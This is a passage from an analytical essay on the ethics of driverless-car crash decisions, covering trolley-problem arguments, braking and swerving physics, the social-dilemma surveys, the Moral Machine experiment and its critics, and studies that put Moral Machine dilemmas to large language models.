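Nyholm and Smids made a stronger claim, that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answered with the standard model of decisions under uncertainty, which works much like Goodall's formula for expected harm. For each action, the car multiplies the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

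In Keeling's view, trolley cases help philosophers work out how to value outcomes, for instance whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die. That question needs an answer whether the outcomes are known or risky, and it makes no sense to calculate expected value before settling what has value.

The reply works if a risk of harm matters exactly in proportion to its probability. But suppose one policy will certainly kill a particular person, and another exposes a thousand people to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Both lead to one death on average, yet many people would find the first policy much worse. A case in which every outcome is certain cannot reveal this difference. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include the unfairness of concentrating a risk on one person, but philosophers would need cases involving risk to learn how much that unfairness matters. Trolley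 cases can therefore supply part of u but, as Goodall rightly says, not all of it.

### Slow enough to stop or too fast to choose

Johannes Himmelreich doubted in 2018 that a car could be in a trolley case. He argued that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, while one going too fast for that will not have enough control to decide whom to hit.

Stopping distances are one way to check this. As in the earlier examples, the table assumes a half-second delay and a grip limit of 8 m/s². It also assumes that the car must move 1.5 m sideways to miss somebody and that it uses all its grip for steering when it swerves.

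| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve clear | Where it can swerve but not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.5 m | 9.3 m | nowhere |
| 50 km/h | 19.0 m | 15.4 m | a stretch of about 4 m |
| 100 km/h | 62.1 m | 30.9 m | a stretch of about 31 m |

At 30 km/h Himmelreich is right, since a car with enough room to swerve also has enough room to stop. At 50 km/h, the car would have room to swerve but not to stop only if a person appeared within a stretch of road that it covers in about a quarter of a second. His argument is weaker at motorway speeds, where that stretch is long. Real cars need a moment to build up a swerve, which shortens the stretch, and pedestrians are rare on motorways, but a fallen load or a stationary car could still force a choice.

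Davnall gave a different reason to expect few such choices, in a paper published online in 2019 and in print the following year. A car's tyres have one limit of grip, which braking and steering have to share. If the limit is 8 m/s², then

braking² + sideways acceleration² ≤ 8²

A swerve that uses 6 of the available 8 m/s² leaves √(64 − 36), or about 5.3 m/s², for braking. Consider a car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts immediately when a person appears 10 m ahead. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the person at about 21 km/h. If it swerves and brakes together, it moves about 2.2 m to the side over the same 10 m but is still travelling at about 38 km/h. It would hit anyone in its new path with about three and a half times the energy of the straight-line collision. According to Nyholm, Davnall concluded that a car in working order will always do best to brake hard without swerving.

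"Always" seems too strong. If harm rises in proportion to energy, swerving does less harm on average whenever the chance of hitting somebody at the side is below about 29%. If harm rises with the fourth power of speed, the threshold is about 8%. A car that estimates a 98% chance that the space is empty should swerve on either assumption, unless swerving is likely to injure its occupants. Davnall's rule makes most sense when the car lacks reliable information about what is beside it, which will often be the case.

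The choice between hitting five people and hitting one can also return. Suppose five people are in the lane and one is at the side. If harm is measured by energy, hitting one person at 38 km/h does as much harm as hitting about three and a half people at 21 km/h, so the car should swerve towards the one. If it rises with the fourth power of speed, hitting the one does as much harm as hitting twelve, so the car should brake and hit the five. Tyre physics makes these cases rarer, but somebody still has to decide how to measure harm before the car can calculate which manoeuvre is better.

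Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also argues against swerving, but he uses the trolley method to reach that view and says that many of the method's critics misrepresent it. Someone can therefore accept the method without accepting that a car should steer towards the smaller group.

### Cases that never happen

Keeling granted, for the sake of argument, that no car will ever meet a trolley case. He compared such cases to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but engineers use the law because real gases often behave in nearly the same way. Similarly, Keeling thinks a simplified case can show which features of an act make it right or wrong, and that the same features will matter in messier situations.

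In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save everyone else. He thinks the car is permitted to brake, even though that leads to more deaths. If he is right, it matters whether the car does harm or allows it, as well as how much harm results.

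Keeling aimed the example at Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, who had written that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. But he refuted a stronger claim than theirs, that nothing else matters. Engineers can accept his example, which counts against a planner that only adds up casualties, and still put nearly all their effort into preventing crashes.

The comparison with gases has a weakness too. Physicists can measure when a real gas departs from the law, for instance at high pressure, and correct for it, but nobody has a similar way to check whether a moral principle that fits an ideal case still holds in heavy traffic. Keeling is right, though, that a case can be informative without ever happening, so the rarity of these cases alone is not a reason to avoid using them to test principles.

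### The choices before the emergency

Himmelreich wanted philosophers to pay more attention to ordinary driving decisions, such as how hard to brake near a crossing when somebody might step out. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) supported a similar shift by describing how the software might work. She expected driverless cars to rely on partially observable Markov decision processes, which model a series of decisions made with incomplete information.

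At each step, the car has a set of probabilities for the states that the world might be in, which engineers call its belief. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible belief. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

value of a policy = expected sum over all steps t of γᵗ × rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A trolley case has one decision with known results, whereas in Roff's model each action changes what the car will face and know next.

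Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child will run out from behind it when the car is 10 m away. The car can stop in time at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h. Slowing down for 50 m adds about 2.4 seconds to the trip. If nothing else is at stake, the policy with the highest expected reward is to slow down only if the penalty for hitting a child is more than 1,000 times the penalty for losing 2.4 seconds. Whoever sets those penalties makes a moral choice. If the car slows down, it can stop for the child, so no dilemma arises at the van.

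The philosopher Allen Wood had made a similar complaint about the trolley problem in general. He thought the real moral question was usually how people had allowed the situation to arise. When the novelist Dorothy Allison was given a related puzzle, about whether to use the only lifeboat to save five people or one, she wanted to know why nobody had provided more lifeboats, and Wood approved of her answer.

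That is often the best question for an engineer to ask, but it does not cover every case. In the truck example, the car may be travelling at a sensible speed in the correct lane when the truck comes towards it, and the car's software still has to produce some response.

Roff also argued that the puzzle disappears whichever moral theory one holds. If the number of lives saved is what matters, the car should save the five. If people have rights, it is wrong to kill anyone, whatever the numbers, unless the theory already makes an exception for the lesser evil. But most philosophers who work on the trolley problem believe in rights and also think that the bystander may turn the trolley. They want to know what the right against being killed forbids, and a theory can include rights without answering that question.

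She has a stronger point about the scope of the debate. Trolley cases do not address whether a city should fence off its streets so that driverless cars can move faster, or whether shops that deliver by driverless car will serve poor districts that lack a supermarket. These decisions may affect many more people than unavoidable collisions do.

### Using verdicts to train software

Roff's other objection concerns training. A program that learns by trial and error needs many trials. She cites a flying robot at Carnegie Mellon University whose developers let it crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate. Developers could simulate a trolley case that often, but they would first have to specify which result counts as right, and philosophers do not agree on that.

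This obstacle is real, but it is not limited to trolley cases. People also don't agree on how many seconds of delay a child's safety is worth, but developers have to put a figure on it, openly or by default. Roff accepts this and wants developers to state and defend the values they build in.

Basl and Behrends identified a subtler problem. They imagined two programmers on the same team. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving. The other wants half the training data to come from unavoidable crashes, because it is so important that the car does the right thing in them. The first replies that training on so many crashes could make the car worse at everything else, and might even lead it into more crashes.

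Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a fleet trained on ordinary driving kills 100 people a year in ordinary crashes. It also faces two forced choices a year and kills five people in each when it could have killed one, which brings the total to 110. Training on crashes corrects both choices, so two people die in them instead of ten. But if it also raises deaths in ordinary crashes by 10%, to 110, the total rises to 112. A team that accepts the principle of saving as many lives as possible should then release the fleet trained on ordinary driving, even though it kills five people instead of one in each forced choice.

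Basl and Behrends do not say that crash training would have this effect. With the figures above, the training would save lives overall if it made ordinary crashes less than 8% deadlier. A company might also avoid the trade-off by giving the car a separate program for emergencies. Basl and Behrends's main point, which does not depend on the figures, is that a trolley case may support a general principle, but the principle applies to the design as a whole, and following it can mean choosing a car that gets the original case wrong.

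LaCroix objected to using such cases as tests. Machine-learning researchers compare their programs on benchmarks, which are sets of data with a way of scoring performance on them. This works well for recognising pictures, because each picture has a correct label. In ethics, some researchers have used people's answers to dilemmas as the correct labels. A high score then means that a program agrees with the average respondent, and LaCroix thinks it is a category mistake to conclude that the program behaves ethically.

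According to LaCroix, a trolley case can show at most what explains certain intuitions, if you have them. He adds that a dilemma, by design, has no right answer. That fits Millar's tunnel, but not every case in the literature. Foot thought it was obvious what the tram driver should do, and hardly anyone defends the surgeon. Engineers could reasonably use some cases with clear verdicts as tests. They don't need a survey or a theory to establish that a planner has failed if it drives onto a crowded pavement to spare its passenger a bruise.

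*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that a company gains customers if people believe its cars are ethical, and that buyers may prefer a car that always puts its passenger first. It warns that if the industry accepts agreement with surveys as proof of ethics, a company could advertise a high score on a test that doesn't measure ethics.

Keeling agrees with much of this and considers it a decisive objection to algorithms such as Leben's, which require the number of people in a collision and each person's chance of survival. But he distinguishes a decision procedure, which is a method for making choices, from a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes a choice right. A utilitarian can believe that the best act is the one with the best results and still advise people to act out of gratitude or kindness, because they will do more good that way. Similarly,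 engineers might learn from trolley cases what matters in a collision without learning how the car should make its decisions.

### Can anyone trust the verdicts?

Keeling gives Kamm's principle of permissible harm as an example of what the trolley literature could offer engineers. Roughly, the principle allows someone to kill one person if the death results from the event that saves the greater number, but not if the death is merely a means of saving them. It therefore permits turning the trolley away, which both saves the five and kills the one, but not pushing a man off the footbridge, which kills him in order to stop the trolley.

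Peter Königs argued in 2022 that this use of the cases also fails, though for a different reason than the other critics gave. He agreed with Keeling that a sound principle behind the verdicts would apply to cars despite all the differences, but he did not think anyone would find one. Philosophers have been looking since the 1970s, and every proposal has faced counterexamples. Königs cited a finding by the psychologist Joshua Greene that most people would not push the man off the footbridge but would pull a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Kamm's principle forbids both, and it is hard to see what moral difference a trapdoor could make.

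The data are also less stable than either side might wish, because the people John Mikhail questioned rejected using a switch to drop a man off a bridge in a very similar case. Königs concluded that morally irrelevant factors probably influence our verdicts on such cases. He advised writers on driverless cars to distrust their reactions to particular crashes and rely on general judgments, for example that motorists should not shift the dangers of driving onto cyclists and pedestrians.

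This is a serious challenge to Keeling, whose motorcyclist example depends on readers sharing his verdict. But particular cases are also a good way to check general judgments. Goodall's two motorcyclists show a flaw in the rule "minimise expected harm", sensible as it sounds, because the rule penalises a rider for having protected herself. The objection survives reflection because people can state the reason for it. A verdict backed by such a reason deserves more trust than an inexplicable reaction to a trapdoor.

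### Ten million passes

The best case for the analogy comes from routine driving, which the critics wanted philosophers to examine. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), used the example of the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle. It protects the vehicle but makes it more dangerous to anyone it hits. A manufacturer who fits bull bars to enough vehicles changes who dies, even without choosing a victim. Small decisions about how a fleet drives can also change who dies.

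Suppose driverless cars overtake cyclists ten million times a year (an invented figure) on roads with oncoming traffic, and engineers are choosing between two positions in the lane.

| Position while overtaking | Cyclists killed | Occupants killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Closer to oncoming traffic | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When a car passes a cyclist, moving outwards cuts the cyclist's risk of death from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million and raises the risk inside the car from 1 to 2 in 10 million. No driver would notice the difference. Human drivers also vary, so nobody decides the overall pattern. But when thousands of cars run the same software, an update that moves them all outwards by the width of a hand can prevent two cyclist deaths and cause one more occupant death each year.

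This answers several objections. The choice doesn't depend on rare emergencies or perfect sensors, the engineers have months to think about it, and the results are fairly predictable even though each pass is uncertain. The engineers also can't avoid the choice by programming cars to brake. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* calls it a continuous trolley problem, and argues that cars distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not anyone has programmed them to. When every path is likely to hurt someone, a car without explicit ethics will still follow whichever path its software scores highest, so Bonnefon and colleagues' description of such cars as "dumbfounded" is misleading.

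It is less clear how much the trolley literature helps with the table. Foot's reasoning about the tram driver would support the outer position, since the cars kill somebody either way and should kill as few people as possible. But the people at risk here do not have fixed roles, as they do in the tram case. The same person may cycle one day and ride in a car the next, and anyone who spends equal time doing each is safer if the cars move outwards. The move protects people who only cycle at the expense of those who only ride in cars. However, the passengers benefit from overtaking, which is a reason for them to carry more of its risk.

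Kamm had imagined a similar case in 1996 involving a driverless ambulance. Its makers had to program it in advance either always to put speed first, even if it would run over pedestrians, or never to do so. If the fast setting saves more patients than it kills pedestrians, everyone might be safer under it when they don't yet know whether they will be a patient or a pedestrian. Kamm asked whether that could ever justify the fast setting. Nyholm notes that Kamm sees important differences between this case and real driverless cars.

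The table also omits the option of waiting behind the cyclist. In his paper on risk management, Goodall cites official US values for 2015 of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. Preventing the three deaths at the outer position is worth about $28 million, or $2.82 for each pass, which is the value of nearly 13 minutes of one passenger's time. If waiting is itself safe, the cars should nearly always wait for a better gap rather than take either position in the table. Someone who treats the problem as a choice between two kinds of victim may never make this calculation.

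### The duties that drivers already have

Under a 2023 proposal from Stanford, driverless cars would instead have the same duties that drivers have now. Traffic law already sets out who must give way and requires drivers to take care not to endanger others. A car that follows these duties does not need to rank possible victims. In the truck example, the car would brake as hard as it could and stay off the pavement, because the pedestrian has done nothing to lose the protection that drivers owe him.

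An advantage of this approach is that other people already know the rules. It also takes account of fault, which the usual trolley cases leave out. But it can lead to more deaths, since the five passengers may die to spare one pedestrian. Existing duties also leave some choices open. For example, where the law sets a minimum distance for overtaking a cyclist, a fleet can obey it at many positions in the lane. The legal standard for human drivers also depends partly on what a person could have done in a split second. It might be reasonable to hold a car to a higher standard if it reacts faster or its makers had years to prepare.

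Basing the rules on law would partly satisfy Himmelreich, who thought philosophers were answering the wrong question. He argued that because people disagree about moral principles, society needs a compromise that most of them can accept, and that no argument about trolleys will produce one. Keeling replied that laws against theft and murder also rest on moral arguments and that nearly everyone accepts them. He added that wide acceptance cannot be enough, since a majority might accept an immoral rule.

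Part of his reply treats Himmelreich as proposing a formula that turns everyone's preferences into a policy. Nyholm reads Himmelreich as wanting public deliberation, in which people with different values look for rules they can all support. On that reading, the two are closer than they seem. Citizens could consider moral arguments, including some about trolley cases, as long as philosophers do not make the final decision.

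### The cost of talking about it

Smith, whose scenario of two trucks and a motorcyclist was an early example of the puzzle, came to regret its popularity. In a 2015 essay, which Robohub reposted as *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, he wrote that driverless cars will sometimes kill people, but that this fact had turned into the illusion that choosing the victims was one of the main challenges. The question journalists, regulators and academics had asked him most often was whom the car should kill. An influential working group he belonged to had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation.

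Smith worried that people would hold back a safer technology until somebody solved the trolley problem. If driverless cars would eventually halve the 32,000 American road deaths a year that Lin cited, delaying their whole introduction by a year would lead to about 16,000 more deaths. Even a perfect answer to the trolley problem could hardly save that many people, because so few crashes involve such a choice.

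The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) adds that the puzzle may mislead the public. People overestimate vivid dangers and neglect familiar ones, so stories about cars that choose victims could make driverless cars seem more dangerous than ordinary traffic. It also argues that commentators who draw any conclusion from the puzzle usually conclude that cars should not distinguish people by age or sex, which is common sense.

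The researchers who made the bull-bar argument see the opposite risk. Nyholm reports that they think people will refuse to use driverless cars if they reject the way the cars handle such crashes, so ignoring the question could also delay the benefits. Neither side had measured a delay. Smith's anecdotes show that people with other work to do were spending time on the puzzle, but not that this kept any cars off the road.

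## What people say the car should do: the social dilemma surveys and the Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had survey evidence for their warning that ignoring crash dilemmas could delay driverless cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reported six online surveys. Most respondents thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they would rather own a car that protected its passengers. The three researchers and several colleagues also built the Moral Machine, a website that collected almost 40 million answers to similar dilemmas from around the world.

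### Six surveys about sacrificing the passenger

Bonnefon and colleagues ran the surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited 1,928 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money, and paid each 25 cents. In most of the scenarios, a car is about to run over pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its passenger. The table gives the main result of each survey. Scores are out of 100 and are medians, except those for the fifth survey, which are averages.

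| People | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger or kill ten pedestrians? | 76% would sacrifice the passenger |
| 451 | The same, with between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approval if the sacrifice saves one pedestrian, rising with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if you and a relative might be the ones in it? | 19 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects its passengers |
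| 267 | Divide 100 points among ways of programming a car | Killing the passenger to save ten gets 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for your own |
| 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Below 50 in every version |
| 393 | Would you consider buying a car if the government regulated this choice? | 21 with the regulation, 59 without it |

People rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a relative in the car, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Their answers changed more when they were asked about buying such a car. Respondents in the first survey also expected real cars to be less self-sacrificing than they thought the cars should be. In 2016, Mercedes seemed to promise that its cars would save their occupants, which was roughly what these respondents said they would buy.

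Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to free-ride instead of doing what would be best for all. Gogoll and Müller argue for a single mandatory setting on similar grounds. Governments often solve such problems by law, as when they require vaccinations before children start school. But these respondents disliked the idea of a law and said it would make them less likely to buy a driverless car. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation may be necessary but may also cause more deaths than it prevents, if it keeps people in ordinary cars for longer.

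The gap between approving of a car and being willing to buy it appeared in surveys with different wordings, so it is probably real, but its size is much less certain. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2015, and even the protective model scored only 50. Respondents also answered the question about buying just after picturing the car killing them, in some versions along with their child, which makes a very rare event seem like the main thing to consider. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that they had measured opinion when the issue was very new, and that it might change.

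*Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, a later paper whose title gives its conclusion, examined how much the dilemmas matter next to other concerns. In one of its studies, 672 business students in Canada divided 100 points among ten technical, legal and ethical issues according to how risky each seemed. This is fairer than asking about dilemmas alone, but the list still brings up dilemmas that people might not have thought of when shopping for a car, and 87% of these students had never come across one before.

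Society could also tolerate the social dilemma. The psychologist Kurt Gray told Science News that accidents would fall even if every driverless car protected its passengers, because the cars would not speed, drive drunk or text.

### How the Moral Machine built its dilemmas

The 2015 surveys varied only a few features at a time. Combining a dozen features produces millions of possible scenarios, far too many for an ordinary survey. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, dealt with this by turning the survey into an online game that people shared with their friends. The game launched in June 2016, was later translated into nine more languages, and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* (2018) reported more than two million players.

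Each Moral Machine dilemma shows two pictures under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer.

Players of the Moral Machine saw 13 dilemmas per session. The software generated one entirely at random. The other twelve included two for each of six factors: species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, for instance, one group was young and the other old. The software also randomised three other factors: whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members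 drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a player was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

### What the players preferred

To estimate the effect of each factor, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method that market researchers use to work out which features of a product matter to buyers. They compared how often players spared characters with one attribute and how often they spared characters with the opposite one:

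effect of age = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old) = 0.49

Because the software varied the other factors at random, their influence evens out over millions of decisions. Exactly one group survives in an age dilemma, so the probabilities of sparing the young and sparing the old add up to 1. An effect of 0.49 therefore means that players spared the young group about 74.5% of the time and the old group about 25.5%. This was one of the three strongest preferences in the experiment.

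All nine effects had a clear direction. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists them from strongest to weakest. Players preferred to spare:

1. humans over pets
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the old
4. people who obey the law over people who break it
5. people of high status over people of low status
6. people of a healthy weight over people who are overweight
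7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. whoever survives if the car stays on course.

Awad and colleagues also ranked individual characters by how strongly respondents preferred to spare them. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest, and the criminal ranked below the dog.

About 490,000 players answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Both men and women spared women more often than men, for example, though the preference was stronger among women.

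### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine effects, put the effects on a common scale and used a program to group the most similar countries, which produced three clusters.

- Western: North America and much of Europe.
- Eastern: countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
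- Southern: Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players in Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. Players in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and players in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly.

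The common scale shows how far a country lies from the average of all countries, so a country can be far below average in its preference for the young and still prefer the young. The clusters therefore don't represent three opposing moralities. The scale also gives the nine factors equal weight, including those on which countries barely differ. The smallest samples are also noisy. If 101 people each finish one session, they make only about 200 choices in dilemmas designed to test age, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ±0.12 on an effect of 0.49.

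### Who played, and what they knew

Because the players chose to take part, they might not represent their countries, as Awad and colleagues admitted. The huge sample doesn't fix this, because the standard error of the age estimate, 0.0008, would be just as small if every player were a young man who liked technology. Awad and colleagues argued that the results fit what is already known about cultures. Countries that differ more from the United States in a long-running survey of values also differed more from it in the game, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the players' choices reflect real differences between countries, but it doesn't show that the percentages hold for whole populations.

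Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who were critics of the project, provided better reassurance. They put simplified versions of the choices to samples built to resemble the American and British public, and got nearly the same preferences. Self-selection probably doesn't explain the results, at least in those two countries.

The objections to the scenarios themselves are harder to answer. The game assumes certainty about who will die and who everyone is. Awad and colleagues called this technologically unrealistic but said they needed it to keep the project manageable. A car's cameras may be able to distinguish an adult from a child, but they can't identify a pedestrian as an executive. The brakes in the example have also failed, which rules out braking, the response most engineers would choose. The game can therefore measure whom people would save if a car had complete information and could not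 stop, but cars on the road are rarely in that situation.

### What if the car could treat everyone equally?

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that players of the Moral Machine seemed to want cars to discriminate because the game forced them to choose whom to save. They randomly assigned 2,352 people to two groups. One group had to decide, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also answer that cars should treat the two equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. When the choice was between children and elderly people, about 80% of the second group still chose equal treatment.

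Bigman and Gray asked another 993 people to choose between two cars. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other also considered age, sex and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. But neither car suited someone who wanted cars to spare children and ignore status, so the result is weak evidence of what people think about age alone.

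In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two answers contained the word "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They argued that the third could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second survey, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. It remained high for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law. For age, even a 27-point fall would leave more than half in favour of equal treatment.

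Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data on how much players thought each factor should matter. After a session, players could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, the most common answer was equal treatment for sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving versus staying on course, but not for species, numbers, age or obeying the law. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the dilemma choices only on status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

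Both sides found that people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status, and they disagree mainly about age. The sliders avoid the loaded wording but are biased in the other direction, because players had just made 13 forced choices and each slider started at a position estimated from them. If a player had saved the children, for example, the age slider started closer to the end that favoured the young.

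The effect of 0.49 doesn't show how the preference for saving the young is distributed among players, because quite different populations could produce it. Suppose half the players always save the young, and the other half ignore age and so save the young half the time. The young then survive in 75% of the dilemmas, almost exactly what Awad and colleagues found. The same result could occur if every player had a mild preference for the young that other factors sometimes outweighed. Awad and colleagues pointed out that the effect of age would have vanished if millions of players had ignored it, but that is true only if nearly all the players had ignored it.

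Paulo and Bigman later argued that people can understand "equal treatment" in different ways, and they proposed the term "impartiality" instead. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, it could treat them equally by tossing a coin, which gives each person the same chance of survival, or by ignoring their ages and saving the two.

### Can the answers justify a rule?

Awad and colleagues thought the three strongest preferences could serve as "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics, though they didn't say governments must adopt them. Their main argument was that people will not buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' rules unacceptable. They noted that Germany's ethics commission had rejected distinctions by age in 2017, and warned governments that do the same to expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

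The paper *Machine Ethics* objects that ethics does not consist of copying the majority, and predicts that parents would be outraged if a school taught children to do whatever most people do. The objection is right about ethics, and it counts against programming a car directly from the results. But it doesn't answer the practical argument, which is a prediction about how the public will behave.

The game doesn't provide enough evidence for that prediction. It recorded which group a player would rather save, not whether the player would be angry at a car that braked in its lane and killed a child, or would refuse to ride in such a car. People put up with many outcomes they would not have chosen. Bigman and Gray also argued that if the game had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants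 racist cars. The players' answers about status show the same gap between what people choose and what they endorse.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* proposes a way to use such data without treating it as binding. People deliberating on a policy consider public attitudes alongside ethical principles and look for an option that fits both. They give attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree and less where there is an ethical consensus. They would reject the preference for saving high-status characters because it conflicts with principles that nearly everyone holds. They would probably keep the preference for saving more lives, which several moral theories support, at least when the people in danger have the same role in the crash. The method gives no obvious answer on age, where the survey evidence is also most divided.

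### Small risks in place of certain deaths

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl describe a German survey that presented small risks instead of certain deaths. Each participant saw a driverless car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. The closer the car came to a road user, the more likely it was to hit them. The chance of any collision was very small and was lowest in the middle of the lane, but a collision would kill everyone involved. The researchers varied how many people were in the other vehicles, whether one of the other road users was a cyclist, and whether the participant was riding in the driverless car.

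On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a collision more likely overall. They did much the same when they imagined themselves in the car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk of death. They also gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one person in it. A cyclist was no more likely to die in these collisions, so participants may have thought cyclists deserve more room because they put others in less danger.

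Krügel and Uhl concluded that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, and that the social dilemma may therefore be milder in ordinary traffic. They compared this to rescuing a child from a burning building, which people are more willing to do if they think they might survive. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 276 participants chose how a car should act when the driver's risk of injury was 10%, 50% or 90%. They chose to save the larger group more often when that risk was lower.

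The altruism in the German survey required little sacrifice, however. When the fuller vehicle held five people for every one on the other side, participants riding in the car moved it only about 8 of the 99 steps further away from that vehicle than when the numbers were equal, based on the researchers' fitted line. The risk of a collision rose slowly near the middle and steeply towards the edges, so a small move added little danger. Krügel and Uhl did not ask anyone to buy the car, which the 2015 respondents had been reluctant to do. They also excluded 56% of the people who started the survey for failing at least one of two questions about how the task worked. That makes the remaining answers more meaningful but less typical of the German public.

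For engineers, this survey is still more useful than the Moral Machine, because it covers something cars do all the time. Its participants gave up a little of their own safety to protect a larger group, as a planner does when it weighs everyone's risk. A car can also brake in its lane instead of moving sideways, and *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes evidence that people prefer this when they don't know how a manoeuvre will turn out.

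### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Since 2024, researchers have put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe each crash in words, ask the model to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and repeat this thousands of times with different characters. They then calculate the same nine effects as for people. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested four models. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52. The table shows some of their rounded figures for people and for OpenAI's GPT-4. A value of 1 would mean that the first group always survives, and 0 that the factor makes no difference.

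| Who is spared | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4 mostly shared people's preferences but applied them far more rigidly. A mild tendency among people to spare pedestrians became a strong rule.

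To sum up the differences in one number, the researchers square the gap between the model and people on each factor, add the nine squares and take the square root. The result is a distance, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. The closest version of GPT-4 scored 0.6, and models from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 0.7 to 0.8. Smaller models from Meta mostly scored between 1.2 and 1.6. A program that chose by coin toss would have an effect of 0 on all nine factors. Its distance would be about 1.1, based on the rounded figures for people, so many of the small models were further from human preferences than random choice would be.

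The newest and largest comparison is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. The distance D shrinks slowly as the size S grows:

D is proportional to S^(−0.10)

On Takemoto's fitted line, a model's distance from people falls by about 21% with each tenfold increase in size, from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to 1.1 at ten billion and 0.7 at a trillion. Size accounts for only half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering came closer to people, with a fitted advantage of about 30% at one billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, and 95% of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

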